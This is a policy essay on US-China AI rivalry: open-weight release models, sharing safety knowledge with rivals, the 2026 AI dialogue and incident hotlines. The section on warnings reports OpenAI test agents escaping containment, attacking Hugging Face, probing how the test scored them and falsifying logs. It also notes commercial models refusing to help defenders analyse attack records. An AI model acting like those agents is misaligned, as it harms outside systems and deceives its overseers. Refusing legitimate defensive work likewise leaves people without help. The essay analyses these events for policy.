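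Restricting an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. In Commey's mathematical model, a group that finds a substitute at an average rate of *λ* per year has a probability of e^(−*λt*) of still lacking one after *t* years. In his illustrative figures, well-resourced attackers wait about 13 months on average, and defenders, such as hospitals and software maintainers, wait about 17. After one year, the attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders 50%, so publishing the AI model would add more to the defenders' abilities if it is equally useful to both.

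This does not make publication safe. Opportunistic criminals may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit. Attackers may also do more harm with a model than defenders can prevent, and nobody can recall the weights if publishing them turns out to be wrong. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards but thinks safeguards can still deter less capable attackers.

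Giving defenders a head start works only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders install protection at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at an average rate of *λ* per year, and the head start lasts *t* years, the chance of success is *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*t*)). The table applies this formula to some of Commey's illustrative rates.

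| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to find a substitute | Length of head start | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | About 13 months | 3 months | 42% |
| About 5 months | About 13 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 3 months | Unlimited | 11% |

A longer delay achieves almost nothing when defenders are slow and attackers are quick. This fits what happened in Project Glasswing, where volunteers could not repair open-source software as fast as Anthropic's model found flaws in it. Money and staff for repairs might have helped more than extra months of secrecy.

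Between states, the most important case is one where a hostile government already has an adequate model. If withholding another model leaves that government's abilities unchanged, the decision depends only on the effects on everyone else. Let *d* be the yearly harm that defenders could prevent with the model, *b* its other yearly benefits, *m* the yearly harm from additional opportunistic misuse, and *I* the one-time loss from not being able to recall it. With a discount rate of *ρ*, publication with safeguards is better than withholding if *b* + *d* − *m* is greater than *ρI*. At Commey's discount rate of 35%, publication would need a net yearly benefit of more than 3.5 to outweigh an irreversible loss of 10.

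The effect of withholding an American model depends partly on how the hostile government got its model. If it stole or secretly built one, defenders elsewhere may have nothing comparable, and withholding could hurt them. But if a Chinese company has published an equally good model, defenders can download it too, and so can opportunistic criminals. Both *d* and *m* then become smaller, and an American release makes less difference either way. It might still help organisations that do not trust a Chinese model or whose governments forbid them to use one.

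Defenders do use such substitutes, as Hugging Face did when responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. The incident shows that restrictions on a company's service can get in the way of legitimate defence. It doesn't show how much GLM contributed because, as Commey notes, nobody tested the models side by side.

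Commey also ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, restricted access in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. When he considered a wider range of assumptions, restricted access was best in 32% of cases and publication with safeguards in 33%. No one has measured the rates that would determine which policy is best, such as how long a capable state needs to find a substitute.

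The model gives a good reason to publish systems that are no better than those already available. It gives much less support for publishing the best American system while China is several months behind, because that release would change what the Chinese government could do, and Commey's simplest case assumes that it would not. The model also leaves out how a published system helps developers build the next one, which is Bostrom's main concern. If two countries each published systems slightly better than the other's, every release would seem to add little, but together the releases would quickly improve the best publicly available system.

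### Open weights as state policy

China has made the spread of open models part of its foreign policy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documents and help for poorer countries. In July 2026 the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai endorsed international open-source cooperation and recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in the city.

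Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish. A company that is behind can attract users by giving away what its American competitors sell, and customers can provide the computing power it lacks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that openness also helped it attract talented people. Government support has probably strengthened a choice that many would have made anyway.

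The policy combines openness abroad with control at home. Chinese rules require public AI services to control content and protect data, and some services must pass security assessments before they launch. The rules give officials no way to recall a model that foreigners have downloaded. A published model can also be difficult to use. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, 11 days after it began selling access, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a government or large company could manage but a small hospital could not.

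American officials see the releases partly as a bid for influence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open models partly for their "geostrategic value", because they could become global standards in business and research. In September 2025 the Commerce Department released tests that found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat misleading Chinese government claims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

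Both governments therefore promote their own open models and want other countries to depend on them. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. Support for American open models has a similar limit, since Chinese developers can download them as easily as American allies can. Neither government has committed to publishing its country's most capable systems, and either could change its policy if it decided the models were helping its rival more than its friends.

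## Can rivals share safety knowledge and warnings while they compete?

A government that would never give a rival its best AI may still want to help the rival avoid accidents, because some accidents would hurt both countries. The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when it developed a lock for nuclear weapons and had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union about it.

### Locks for a rival's bombs

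The lock, called a permissive action link, is a coded switch in the circuits that arm a weapon. Soldiers can guard the weapon, move it and load it onto an aircraft, but they cannot set it off without the code. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft guarded by only a few Americans. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962.

That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech that he partly intended for Soviet listeners. He explained what they did and why a nuclear power would want them, but not how to build them. The Soviet Union later put similar locks on its own weapons. The United States risked very little by sharing the idea, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and it stood to benefit, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of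 Americans.

Later American governments were less willing to help. China asked about the locks in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused to explain them for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had decided not to share the locks with Pakistan either. The administration spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistani officials also suspected that American devices might contain a hidden off-switch.

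In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and withheld it from others. Part of his answer is that the locks on nuclear weapons became more complex. Soviet engineers could work out the details of the early locks from the basic idea. Later locks sat deep inside the warhead, so Americans could not explain them properly without discussing the warhead. People also pass on complex technology largely by working together. Ding argues that this succeeds only if scientists on both sides already trust each other, because they can then find out what the other side needs and judge what they can safely leave out.

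American and Russian weapons scientists built that kind of trust after the Soviet Union collapsed. They began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and their governments agreed in 1994 to cooperate on the safety and security of warheads. Chinese and American laboratories started similar exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these ended a few years later amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

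Friendly governments are also more likely to let their scientists meet, so good relations might explain both the trust and the help. Russia in the 1990s was far less of a rival than the Soviet Union had been. Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology is easier to accept than his claim about trust, because there are too few cases to separate the effect of scientific contacts from that of politics.

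The United States and China may have let useful trust between their nuclear experts weaken. Siegfried Hecker, who used to run the Los Alamos laboratory, describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) how contacts that resumed in the early 1970s soon spread to nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, where China was a latecomer and eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI, an organisation that tries to reduce nuclear dangers, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Like Ding, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that cooperation on AI in a later emergency may depend on experts getting to know each other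 now.

### When safety encourages risk

Locks on weapons can also make a government worry less about theft, so it may keep the weapons at more bases or closer to a border. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models this problem in races for risky technology. In the model, making a technology safer can lead competitors to take more risks with it, which offsets some or all of the benefit.

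A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a state can develop AI carefully, with a 5% risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, or hastily, with a 40% risk but a better chance of winning the race. The state values victory at 1 and defeat at 0, so each choice is worth the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the chance of winning.

| The state's position | Chance of winning if careful, if hasty | Value of being careful | Value of being hasty | Resulting risk of disaster |
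|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50%, 75% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 5% |
| Level, after research halves both dangers | 50%, 75% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Far behind, without the research | 5%, 25% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 40% |

When the state is level with its rival, halving the dangers makes it worthwhile to rush, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. If research cut both dangers by 90%, the state would still rush, but the risk would fall to 4%. Sharing a modest safety technique with a rival is therefore less certain to reduce the danger than sharing a very good one, unless the two sides also agree to limit their speed.

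The last row also fits Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's other finding, that helping a lagging state catch up can lower the risk to both sides. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite result because, in its model, a state that is far behind accepts defeat. Which model is the better guide depends on whether a desperate government would gamble or give up, which neither model can settle.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

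A leading state might ask for restraint in exchange for its help, as the nuclear powers did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. They point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though they accept that alliances also explain some of this restraint.

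In their model, two countries make discoveries in basic AI, and any new discovery by the more advanced country might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research also causes accidents that hurt both countries. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either country breaks the deal, they race.

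If the leader shares its knowledge and the laggard stops experimenting in return, the laggard gets that knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. But the deal requires a leader that fears losing a race and a laggard that does not expect to win it.

Stafford and Trager consider a case in which each country that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery by the front-runner has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 per period from then on, and the loser loses 4. The laggard's chances in this table follow from those odds, assuming both countries keep racing.

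| Discoveries between leader and laggard | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Will the leader share? | Will the laggard stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No | Yes |

The bargain works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind the leader, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect appears when basic AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If basic AI is worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop even without a bargain. If it is worth too much, the bargain fails at any gap. Raising the stakes of the final breakthrough can make the bargain easier, because a leader with a lot to lose will make concessions to avoid even a small chance of losing.

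The leader might prefer to give the laggard money rather than knowledge, but the laggard would have little reason to trust the leader to keep paying. As the gap grew, the laggard would lose its ability to race, and the leader could stop the payments. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

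In the model, the laggard accepts that the leader will win, even though losing harms it. It would be very hard to persuade Beijing to accept this while American officials talk of AI dominance. A government that thought losing would end its independence would need a great deal of shared knowledge in return. Most members of the nuclear bargain gave up less, since many had an ally with nuclear weapons or no serious wish for their own. The AI bargain would also require the leader to share the kind of knowledge that American export controls are meant to keep from China. The paper's useful but more limited finding is that a laggard that can still threaten to race has some protection against a leader that breaks its promises, and that this threat can work without perfect monitoring.

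### Which research rivals could share

Locks for nuclear weapons were unusually easy to share because they did not improve the weapons. AI safety research is often harder to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into commercial products. A method that makes a model follow its developer's wishes more reliably would also be useful to an army.

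"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares areas of AI safety research by the risks of working on them together. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

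Bucknall and his colleagues found the best prospects for cooperation in verification methods and in shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling a dangerous model. Both sides need to understand a verification device before they can trust it, so secrecy would defeat its purpose. Rivals can share a protocol for who must approve a risky experiment without revealing how to build the model. Bucknall and his colleagues were more cautious about testing for dangerous capabilities and about shared technical infrastructure. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about biological weapons, and a rival can learn from the results what the model can do. Shared computers or software could give a rival's spies a way into a state's systems.

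RAND takes a more restrictive view, suggesting that the United States may be safer if it avoids technical cooperation with China and concentrates on risk management and incident reporting. That would rule out joint work on verification devices, so the two governments might not have them when they needed them for a treaty. RAND's approach is still a reasonable place to start, because a warning about an accident can protect a rival without teaching it much about AI.

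### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials have been discussing such steps since 2023. In November of that year, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

The American and Chinese delegations were badly matched in expertise and aims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American team of technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of risk, while China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks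 on climate.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The understanding included no way to verify compliance, and neither government had said it wanted machines to make that decision. The two sides had also agreed to a second round of AI talks but did not hold it before Biden left office. The Asia Society says the channel did not survive the change of president because of how the American side staffed it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, September 2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

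Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a foreign ministry briefing, reported that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, took charge of the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced that they held the first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, but some reports called the meeting planned for November the first.

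After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
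| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are very short and almost identical apart from the name. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would send. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, by contrast, spoke about keeping AI under human control.

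Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Exchanging testing procedures fits the cautious approach RAND recommends, but exchanging the tests themselves, or their results, would raise the problems that concern Bucknall and his colleagues.

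On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Bessent's phrase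 also does not define a major operation or specify how much the human must do.

Trump said that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

The two leaders discussed AI in November, as promised. It is unclear whether Bessent and He also held the next session of the formal dialogue. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe the presidents' meeting but report no separate session with its own agenda or results. They also do not report that the incident channel had begun to work. The visible results were an oral understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails.

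### What a warning would have to say

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of what the channel might have to handle. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test scored them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

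The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders and forged records, and they might well have suspected American intelligence. The American government could not have told them the truth until nine days after the attack began, because OpenAI did not know it before then.

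A channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as admissions of responsibility. The country under attack must be able to ask whether the intruders belong to one of the other country's developers, and the other country needs a way to find out quickly. Once the developer recognises the agents as its own, a useful notice might cover the following points, some more sensitive than others.

| Content of the notice | Use to the country that receives it | What it could give away |
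|---|---|---|
| When the incident began and which systems the agents reached | Finding and isolating affected machines | Little |
| Whether the agents are still running and who can stop them | Deciding whether to cut connections | How well the developer controls its models |
| Whether anyone ordered the intrusion | Telling an accident from an attack | Little, but the claim is hard to prove |
| How the agents got in | Closing the same gap elsewhere | A software flaw that spies could use |
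| What the model is able to do | Judging what it might try next | The capability of an unreleased system |

The first notice could leave out most of the last two rows. To block intruding agents, a bank needs to know which accounts and addresses they are using, but not how OpenAI trained them. But withholding the flaw that let the agents in would leave other Chinese organisations exposed to it, so officials would have to decide quickly which secrets to disclose.

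In the United States, the first person to learn of a serious AI incident will usually work for a company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He also thought the channel between the governments would need dedicated technical staff. California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the reports go to a state emergency office and are normally due within 15 days. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents set deadlines of hours, although they were not written for runaway AI agents. A company that fears lawsuits or a criminal investigation may also be slow to admit that its model broke into a foreign computer.

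How serious an incident must be to warrant a warning is a matter of judgement. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to VOA that the channel would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, because it did no such harm. But a warning is most useful before harm occurs. Triolo's suggested threshold, an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country, would catch problems earlier and produce many more notices.

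The recipient must also decide whether to believe a notice, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway model. Suppose China thinks an attack from American computers is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. It expects the United States to admit every accident, and to call a deliberate attack an accident 30% of the time. A notice would then lower China's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 23%. Without a notice, China would conclude that the attack was certainly deliberate. That would have been a dangerous mistake in July, when nobody in Washington could have sent a notice because OpenAI had not yet recognised its own agents. A state that trusts the channel too much could therefore take silence as proof of a deliberate attack, unless the other side can use the channel to say that it does not know yet.

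In a paper from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, Chinese researchers also warn that a deeply mistrustful government could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. Another Chinese expert, whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrower steps, including exercises in which both countries work through an imaginary incident. An exercise based on the July attack would show officials, before a real crisis, how long it takes to find the right person at a company.

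### How much a hotline can do

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship could allow, VOA reported. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. McGuire still thinks talking could help the governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other.

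The history of American communication with China supports his caution. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The two countries set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but China refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has tended to cut off military contacts to show its displeasure, so the channels have been least reliable during crises.

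The new AI channel could suffer in the same way because it grew out of the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China had threatened countermeasures against the latest chip controls and that the trade truce faced a deadline in January. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He might also stop meeting about AI. But the channel has an advantage over Geneva because both men can speak directly to their presidents.

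Supporters of the channel can point to the Cold War, when rivals who agreed on very little learned to exchange warnings. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders would have time to think and translators would make fewer mistakes.

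The Washington-Moscow hotline had its first real test during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israel attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the crew and had no other purpose. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for an American entry into the war. An AI notice would similarly explain a frightening event before the other side had to guess what it meant.

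In a 1971 agreement, an even closer precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both were adding to their arsenals at the time, so competition alone does not prevent rivals from exchanging warnings. But they had just spent years negotiating limits on missiles, and their officials knew each other far better than American and Chinese AI officials do now.

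Governments could still mislead each other over hotlines. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter protested over the link and received an explanation he considered false. The Soviet Union was used to exchanging nuclear warnings, but when the civilian reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, Swedish workers detected the radiation before Moscow had announced anything. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. AI has no equivalent of the radiation detector in Sweden, so a country might never learn that another country's system had caused an accident on its territory.

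*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The United States and the Soviet Union formed this habit slowly. In 1987, 24 years after their first hotline, they agreed to open risk reduction centres, whose staff have since handled routine notices about missiles and inspections day and night. Because the staff used the equipment constantly, they knew that it worked and who would answer. By contrast, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.
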